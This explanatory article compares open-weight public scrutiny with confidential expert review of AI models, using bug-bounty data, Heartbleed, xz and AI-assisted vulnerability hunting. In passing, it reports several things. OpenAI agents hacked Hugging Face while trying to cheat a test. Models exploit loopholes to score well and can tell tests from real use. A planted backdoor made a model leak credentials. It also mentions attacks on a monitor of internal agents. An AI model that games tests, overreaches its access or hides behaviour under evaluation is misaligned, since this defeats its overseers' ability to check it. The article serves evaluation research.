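# Public scrutiny and confidential expert review of AI models: which finds more flaws?

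## The two ways of checking a model from outside

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to what users type. The developer decides who gets this file, and that decision affects how people outside the company can check the model for flaws. In public scrutiny, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can examine them and report what they find. In confidential review, the developer keeps the weights but lets a few selected experts see more than ordinary customers see, under agreed limits on what those experts may disclose. Large companies disagree about which works better, and the evidence is patchy.

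### Weights, safeguards and flaws

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts). A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or by having their own software send requests to a programming interface (API). Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A law firm might use it to get better legal drafts.

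Safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, can be built into a model or run separately. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are part of the weights. Filters on questions and answers run separately, on the developer's servers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens queries to its closed models for hacking and bioweapons risks and can shut down accounts, but a downloaded model comes with no such filter, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. In guidance described by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact.

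The flaws that outside checkers mainly look for include jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model that refuses a plain request for malware may write it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and that the altered model disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger was present.

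A capability surprise is an ability or behaviour that others encounter before the developer has found or reported it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a serious one, in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the attack in July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of a CNBC report.

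### The case for each

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a full case for public scrutiny in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They argue that once a model's weights are public, researchers whom the developer did not choose can audit it for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Regulators, civil society and companies that build on the model can evaluate it too. Red teams, who attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, can use the same public tools as real attackers. Some research into how a model arrives at its answers is possible only with access to the weights. Other people can also repeat a test, so nobody has to rely on one examiner's result.

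In its strongest form, the case for public scrutiny is that no one can know in advance who will spot a given flaw, and that a developer who picks the examiners also unintentionally limits which questions get asked. Bengio and colleagues accept a weaker version, that a wider pool of examiners makes harmful flaws more likely to come to light, "though this is not guaranteed". Tse and colleagues concede that the benefit depends on whether outsiders have the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

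Much of the industry backs the claim. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM and others signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprinted. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that OpenAI signed later. The signatories argue at length from competition, cost and customers' control over their own tools. Their strongest point about checking is that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, gave the usual reason for optimism, which is that everyone can see the flaws in an open model and people can fix what they can see.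 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier said that more people can find and repair flaws in an open model, but more people can also exploit them.

The best-known backers of confidential review are Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI is on both lists, but a company can consistently favour open weights in general and private inspection for its own closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised something similar. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

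Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* sets out Anthropic's reasoning for confidential review. A developer can't publish information that would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets, such as details of training and computing power, but it can show much of this to a trusted evaluator under contract. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer does, though the company admits the parallel is imperfect. It says the evaluators should be experts who understand how a test can mislead, since a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims. They should also have no financial stake in the company, have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish.

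This case is strong because much of the relevant evidence is not in the weights. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to investigate an incident by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of that evidence. Selected evaluators can also examine a model before its release, whereas the public cannot. This matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the copies if a serious flaw turns up afterwards.

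Both claims come largely from companies that benefit if people believe them. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their arguments could still be right, but judging them requires better evidence than the companies' own statements.

A developer can use both confidential review and public scrutiny, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Before publishing the model's weights in August 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, according to Tse and colleagues. The public scrutiny that followed included a September report from Anthropic, a competitor, which argued that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, Newsroom America reported.

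### Numbers, depth and publicity

The argument over "open" and "closed" models conflates how many people examine a model, how much access they have, and who sees the results. An open model doesn't necessarily have many people studying its internals and publishing everything they find, and the reviewers of a closed model aren't necessarily a few experts bound to secrecy, though people tend to assume both.

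Closed models may well have more people testing them than open-weight models do. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Most of them are not looking for flaws, but anyone who tries a strange prompt to see what happens is in a sense searching for them. Publishing a model's weights allows people to examine it but does not ensure that anyone will. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), and it is hard to believe that anyone has examined most of them carefully. Fewer people can examine the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues make this observation about attackers, but university laboratories need the same resources.

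Access to a model ranges from seeing only its outputs (black-box) to seeing all its internals and being able to retrain it (white-box). Anyone who downloads a model's weights and has the necessary hardware gets white-box access. A confidential reviewer may get more than that in one respect and less in another, for example internal documents but no weights.

Reviewers with private access can still publish their findings. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of one section of its February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) then published its verdict that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Conversely, anyone who finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model can keep it secret, and an attacker has good reason to.

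The table below compares real cases on these variables. Two of the cases need some introduction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, including the raw reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests open and closed models on the same benchmarks and publishes the scores, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

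| Case | Who looks | How deep | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's models (closed) in everyday use | Millions of users | Outputs only | Anyone, if the user posts them |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) after release | Anyone who downloads it; nobody has a count | All the weights | Anyone, if the finder publishes |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) in Gray Swan's tracker | One company | Tests of behaviour, though the weights are available | Everyone |
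| Internal models of four developers in METR's pilot | One nonprofit | Internal models with their raw working | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Narrow reviews for Anthropic by SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit | One nonprofit | Less information than Anthropic's other tiers of evaluators get | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic agrees |

Most pairs of rows differ in more than one column. If ChatGPT's users find a flaw that METR missed, or vice versa, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the number of people checking or the depth of their checking made the difference.

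Gray Swan's scores avoid this problem because the searcher and the tests stay the same, but they measure how easily a model breaks, not whether public scrutiny or confidential review finds more flaws. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, Nemotron gave way within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Closed models can also do badly on other tests. On a test of whether models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also closed, did so 62.8% of the time.

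### Reading a record of discoveries

Counting the known flaws that each method found is a useful way to compare public scrutiny with confidential expert review. But the count can be biased in several ways, some in favor of public scrutiny and some in favor of expert review.

Many flaws found in confidential reviews never reach the public record. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the AI company's consent. Findings that are published may appear only in summary. METR lists an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities", but the summary does not give the number. The public record therefore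 undercounts what confidential reviewers find, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate. It also omits some results of public scrutiny, since attackers hide their best jailbreaks and people who search an open model and find nothing seldom write it up.

Some models also get more attention than others. Özcan and colleagues note that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old. People looking for flaws probably focus on widely used models. A model with thirty published jailbreaks may be worse than a model with two, or more people may have attacked it.

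A plain count also ignores severity. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, can do more damage than fifty prompts that each draw out one rude answer, and so can a backdoor that leaks passwords. If public scrutiny found the fifty prompts and confidential review found the jailbreak, a count of fifty to one would be accurate but nearly useless for comparing the two methods.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. If a model has *N* flaws and a search has the same chance *p* (the detection probability) of finding each one, the expected number of finds is *N* × *p*. We would expect ten finds from a search that catches half of a model's 20 flaws, but also from one that catches 1% of a model's 1,000 flaws. The number of finds alone therefore can't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the search.

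There is some reason to think *p* is often low. Tse and colleagues treat ordinary tests of inputs and outputs as a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented on the six METR researchers at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that in audits of large systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach. He works for a vendor and offers no data, but his point is sound and applies equally to volunteers who examine an open-weight model in their spare time.

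One way around this difficulty is to plant the flaws. ProjectDiscovery knew that its altered Qwen model contained a backdoor because its own researchers had put it there. If examiners receive models with planted flaws and report what they find, *N* is known and anyone can calculate *p*. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident or that a real attacker hid, and the result doesn't show how many flaws of those other kinds a model has.

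## What more searchers add: the arithmetic and the record in software

The belief that a crowd finds more flaws than a team comes from software, where people have argued about it for more than 25 years. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Raymond was writing about open-source software, whose source code (the instructions programmers write) anyone can read and change.

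That version of Linus's law fits problems that people run into in ordinary use. If a word processor crashes whenever someone pastes a table, its users will notice within hours. But a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so someone has to go looking. Whether the law holds for such flaws depends on how many people look and how likely each is to find one.

### When a crowd beats a team

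Suppose a model has a particular flaw and *n* people search for it. Each has the same chance *p* of finding it, and no one's success depends on anyone else's. One searcher misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a thousand casual searchers each have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. For five experts with a 20% chance each, it is 67%. On these invented numbers, one expert is equivalent to about 220 casual searchers. Changing the assumptions behind the numbers shows when a crowd or a team of experts does better.

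First, the searchers may share tools. Suppose everyone uses the same program for attacking chatbots, and it can't trigger half of the flaws of this kind. We can double each person's chance of finding the flaws it can trigger, so that their average chance stays the same. Both groups now do worse, and extra people help much less. Ten thousand people with the same program would still miss the flaw half the time, while ten thousand independent searchers would almost certainly find it.

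Second, the flaw may lie outside the experts' field. Five cybersecurity specialists would probably do badly with a flaw that appears only when someone writes to the model in Yoruba, so their chance of finding it might drop to 0.1% each. If ten of the thousand casual searchers speak Yoruba and each has an independent 20% chance, those ten together have about an 89% chance of finding the flaw.

Third, the flaw may take weeks of work to find. Most casual searchers give up after an evening, so each might have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A thousand of them would mostly repeat the same early work. More searchers also add little when finding the flaw requires knowledge that few people have. People with no training in chemistry can't tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, however many of them try.

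| Situation | 1,000 casual searchers | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches independently | 63% | 67% |
| Everyone shares a tool that misses half of such flaws | 43% | 46% |
| The flaw is outside the experts' field, but ten of the crowd know the field | 96% | 0.5% |
| The flaw takes weeks to find | 0.1% | 67% |

Whether a thousand amateurs find more flaws than five experts depends on the kind of flaw. A crowd does well on flaws that the right person would find easily, when no one knows in advance who that person is, but flaws that need sustained work suit a team of experts better.

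### What a clean report is worth

Most people who rely on a check want to know how much to trust a clean report. If 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and a search catches such a flaw 65% of the time, roughly the rate that the crowd and the experts each achieved in the simplest case, it will catch 13 of the 20 and miss seven. It will also clear the 80 sound models, assuming that it raises no false alarms. Of the 87 models with a clean report, seven, or about 8%, are flawed.

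This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the belief before the search that the flaw exists and *D* is the chance that the search would catch it, the belief after a clean report should be:

*b*(1 − *D*) / (*b*(1 − *D*) + 1 − *b*)

If *b* is 20%, a failed search that had a 99% chance of success would lower *b* to about 0.25%, while one that had a 5% chance would barely change it.

When no one has reported a flaw in an open-weight model a year after its release, we can't tell how much that should reassure us, because we don't know how many people searched. If we start with a 20% belief that the flaw exists, and each searcher has a 0.1% chance of finding it, the formula lowers that belief to about 8% after 1,000 people search and find nothing, but only to 19% after 50 do. A confidential reviewer at least knows who searched, for how long and with what access, and can publish those facts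 even when the findings have to stay private.

### Attackers search too

Adding searchers does not always help, because some of them are attackers. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

Anderson starts from a model of software reliability in which each bug has a small chance of showing up in any one test. Testers find the obvious bugs first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. After a long period of testing and fixing, the chance that the next test causes a failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on the code's initial quality, so ten times as much testing makes the system about ten times as reliable.

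In this calculation, hiding the code doesn't lengthen an attacker's search if it slows attackers and defenders by the same factor, whatever that factor is. Suppose it makes every bug four times harder to find. Defenders who test for 10,000 hours without the code then achieve only as much as they would in 2,500 hours with it, so they leave more bugs behind. An attacker who could see the code would need about 2,500 hours to find one of those bugs, and an attacker who can't see it needs about 10,000. The attacker would also have needed about 10,000 hours if both sides had been able to see the code from the start.

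The advantage cancels only if both sides have the same access. If defenders can see the code and attackers can't, the defenders keep the advantage. This is a good argument for confidential review of closed models. But enough outside testers can outweigh that advantage. In Anderson's example, dozens of staff test a commercial product with access to the code, then tens of thousands of outsiders test it without access. Even if the code makes each staff member 100 times as effective, he says, the outsiders soon account for most of the progress. At that ratio, the six METR researchers at Anthropic would be as effective as 600 outsiders working for the same length of time.

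Anderson's result also assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. He doesn't think real systems meet these conditions, and much of his paper is about what happens when the conditions don't hold.

Developers often fix bugs late. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Bugs can also be related, so finding one leads to others. The security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for most of 20 years, and the lack of published attacks was not evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

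Searchers' motivation also matters. Anderson says that evaluators paid by the vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, so they worked hard to break the encryption. This difference in motivation favours public scrutiny, because a developer would find it hard to hire people who want to break its product that badly.

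An attacker also has an easier job than a defender, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year, since a million bugs divided by a billion hours is one bug per thousand hours. The defender has 10 million hours of testing a year, 10,000 times as much, and finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his inputs give the lower figures, which make his point stronger.)

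He suggests some things that could reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 helpers, though that is still a tiny effort next to the defender's. A single repair might remove a whole class of bugs. Developers could also make the part of the system that has to be secure small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

If AI models have anything like this many jailbreaks, a review could find thousands of them and leave attackers almost as well off as before. The developer's ability to remove whole classes of flaws at once would then matter more than which method finds more of them. If a model has only a few serious flaws, finding each one matters a great deal.

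### What bug bounties show

Companies have for years run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws in their products, so there are data on what extra searchers add. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is a study of 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many companies.

Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds, and one with ten times as many had 12.6 times as many. Adding people therefore showed no sign of diminishing returns, but keeping the same people did, because each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. (The paper gives the limit as about 40 in one place and 400 in another.) They conclude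 that each researcher has a particular set of skills, finds the flaws those skills can uncover, and then does better to move to another programme.

Finds also became rarer with time, roughly in proportion to time since launch raised to the power −0.4, so a programme's tenth week brings about 40% as many finds as its first. Some of the decline happens because researchers leave for newer programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Something similar may well happen with AI models, since a newly released model is more interesting to attack than last year's, even if far more people still use the old one.

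The 1.10 doesn't prove that crowds beat teams. Programmes with generous rewards or badly written software attract more researchers and also produce more finds, so the extra finds may not be due to the extra researchers. The data are records of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing seem to be missing. If every researcher in the data has at least one find, finds are almost bound to rise about as fast as researchers. Maillart and colleagues also had no information on how many hours people spent searching. They had no team to compare with the crowd, so we can't tell what five full-time experts would have found for the same money.

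*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares outsiders with staff, using 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders filed nearly half of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The two groups found significantly different types of flaws. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already released. Outsiders also reported more of the flaws rated critical. These findings are better evidence for using both groups than for choosing one.

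Atefi and colleagues also counted how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. In the versions that ordinary users run, this happened to 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws. A second person would have found some of the others if the developers had taken longer to fix them. Still, the low overlap suggests that different people find different flaws, as Anderson's model requires, and that an attacker may be using a flaw that no defender has found.

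Nobody knows how many flaws a model has, but the overlap between the two groups' findings could also help estimate the number. Suppose confidential reviewers find 40 flaws, the public finds 30, and six are on both lists. The public found six of the reviewers' 40, or 15%. If its 30 flaws are also 15% of all the flaws in the model, the total is 200. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true total is probably higher, since easy flaws tend to end up on both lists, but even a rough estimate would be useful. Both groups would have to share their lists with someone, which confidential reviewers often can't do.

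The best-known objection to Linus's law comes from Robert Glass, who called it a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He argued that the useful number of code reviewers is two to four, and that additional reviewers find new bugs at a much lower rate.

Glass and Maillart et al. can both be right, because they describe different searches. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a bug, four of them will catch it 94% of the time, and a fifth adds only three percentage points. If each has a 0.1% chance, the five-hundredth reviewer still adds more than half as much as the first. Glass's rule makes sense for competent colleagues reading the same code for ordinary mistakes. By the time a bounty programme opens, the company's own staff have usually removed the flaws that such reviewers catch.

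### Heartbleed and xz

Two famous cases test Linus's law in open-source code that much of the internet depended on. The first is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that websites use to encrypt traffic. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The flaw reached users in March 2012, and nobody reported it until April 2014, when about 17% of the web's secure servers were vulnerable.

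Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but very few people seem to have done so. One of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed it before release and missed the mistake. A handful of volunteers maintained the program, only one of them full-time, on donations of about $2,000 a year. "In these cases, the eyeballs weren't really looking", said Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation. Heartbleed shows that publishing something does not always attract many searchers, but it doesn't refute the idea that many searchers find more flaws.

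After two years in which nobody reported the flaw, a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. The timing would be a surprising coincidence if everyone had been searching at random, so something may have drawn attention to that kind of code. If so, the chance of finding a flaw can change quickly, and a long period without reports is weak evidence that nobody will find one in the following month.

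The second case is a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to the project, became a trusted maintainer, and added hidden code that could give an attacker control of a computer through its remote login system. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings before the backdoor reached most of the systems it could have affected.

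Supporters of open code can fairly claim this as a success. No one would have assigned Freund to audit a compression tool, and he could trace the problem because he had the code. But he was a highly skilled engineer who happened to be measuring something else, and the backdoor could easily have spread if the delay had been smaller. Openness had also let the attacker join the project. Reading the public code repository would not have revealed the whole attack, because part of it was only in the packaged files that users downloaded. An open-weight model with secret training data has a similar problem, since people can examine the weights but not the data used to produce them.

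Neither case shows what would have happened if the code had been closed. A reviewer paid by a company might have found Heartbleed within a month, or the flaw might have gone unnoticed for ten years.

### When the searchers are AI systems

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at the company used the model to search open-source code that people had been reviewing for decades.

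The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. The team ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same bug. The team started with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain one. Finally, another copy of the model assessed whether each reported flaw was real and important.

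One of the finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. Finding it took about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. One success in a thousand runs looks much like the thousand casual searchers at 0.1% each, except that a small team could buy the runs and send each one to a different place, whereas volunteers choose where to look and many choose the same places.

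Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. This is an extreme case of searchers sharing a blind spot. Those tools feed a program random or altered files and watch for crashes, and were very unlikely to produce the unusual kind of file that triggers this flaw. A different kind of searcher found it in several hundred runs.

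Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found thousands of other serious flaws, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of its potential finds when the team wrote, and the team kept the details of the rest private. Some confirmation comes from outside Anthropic. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's official account said Anthropic had sent "real patches". *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a post by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, saying that an earlier Anthropic model had led to fixes for 22 security bugs and that Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities in its first evaluation. For comparison, Atefi and colleagues' data contain about 170 outside reports a year on Firefox, including duplicates.

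Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If that is right, the bugs survived because too few skilled people had spent enough time looking for them, even though Firefox is famous and open source, and Mozilla pays for bug reports. This is a reason to doubt that volunteers will examine an open-weight model thoroughly.

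Mythos found much less in curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported that the model had found only one vulnerability. He saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools used on curl, and he thought the excitement about it was mainly marketing. Mythos may have found less in curl than in Mozilla's software because curl is smaller, or because the earlier tools had already found what Mythos would have found.

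Five months later, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that curl's release of 14 October would fix 22 security flaws, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Unless all 22 were introduced after May, the earlier search missed some. A near-clean report, even from a very capable searcher, was weak evidence that few flaws remained.

The number of people is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny. A few employees with a strong model and $20,000 found flaws in OpenBSD that the public had missed since the 1990s. Counting runs would not be much better, because a thousand runs of one model probably share many blind spots. They are worth more than one independent searcher but fewer than a thousand. A better measure would include how many different AI systems and human specialists searched, how much time or computing power each used, and which parts they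 covered.

These searches also combined features of public scrutiny and confidential review, because anyone could read the code but only a few organisations could use the best searcher, Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic gave it to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. How much the public can find in an open system now depends partly on which AI tools companies let people use.

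AI searchers may not do as well on AI models as on ordinary software. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm whether one is real. Many of the flaws people look for in a model have no such test. If a search produces 10,000 answers that might help someone build a weapon, an expert may have to read them to find out which ones would.

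## What each level of access lets an examiner find

An examiner's chance of finding a flaw depends partly on what they can see and do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things a developer can give an outside evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box tests

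Black-box access, which shows only the model's outputs, is enough to run benchmarks, try jailbreaks and test how well the model does at dangerous tasks. Developers can give private evaluators better black-box access than the public has by switching off filters, showing them the model's raw reasoning, or lending them a "helpful-only" version, which never learned to refuse harmful requests. These extras matter because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the examiner doesn't know whether it could have helped. A helpful-only version will try, so the examiner can see how far it gets.

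Black-box testing is limited because examiners can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can't see every output that one input might produce. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, an examiner would have to ask the question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer.

Grey-box access, which shows some of the internals, can make this much quicker. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. If the developer reveals these probabilities, an examiner can multiply those of the successive words in a dangerous answer and learn from one calculation that, for example, the model would write it once in 10,000 tries. But the examiner has to think of the answer first. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box access. Training a model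 on examples of a task can bring out abilities that prompts alone did not, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do.

White-box access adds all the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes between reading an input and producing an output. An examiner can train a probe, a simple program that reads the activations and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. A program can use the gradients to search for a jailbreak instead of guessing. Examiners can also alter the activations directly and see whether the model behaves harmfully. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks of this kind uncovered capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed.

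How much access an examiner needs depends on the claim they want to make. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which shows that something can happen. One genuine transcript of a jailbreak proves that the jailbreak worked. A claim about how often a model gives harmful answers is much harder to support, because the developer may change the model without notice. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Outsiders also can't separate a closed model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it, so they may credit the model with behaviour that comes from those additions.

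The millions of people who use closed models are well placed to find jailbreaks, but they would struggle to show that one is rare or no longer works. Someone with a downloaded model, by contrast, can repeat a test on exactly the same weights a year later. Michaelov and colleagues point out that even having the weights is sometimes not enough to explain a behaviour, because the explanation may lie in the training data or code.

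### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues combine their three dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They designed the levels partly to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
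|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, copies saved during training, and filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, any method of fine-tuning, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics left out of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how its safeguards work, and brief statements about its own tests | The model's tools and settings in real use, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the rules on which staff can use the model |
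| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Real evaluators have had much less time than this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In that time evaluators can run tests they already have and catch obvious problems. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model, or repeat one that went wrong.

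The information an examiner receives can also be limited. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. This assurance has some value, since a developer that had found a serious problem would have had to lie to give it. But METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had run its tests or whether those tests covered the right problems.

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor can be very hard to detect from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. An evaluator who receives 2,000 pages of internal reports and has five days to review them will not read most of them. A developer could therefore look generous by providing a lot of documents but very little time.

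As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave outside evaluators more than 20 working days, and they reported that evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. They thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" of the leading companies. Their survey covers only arrangements that companies made public, and it predates the near-employee access that six METR researchers received at Anthropic in October.

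### Downloaders and private evaluators

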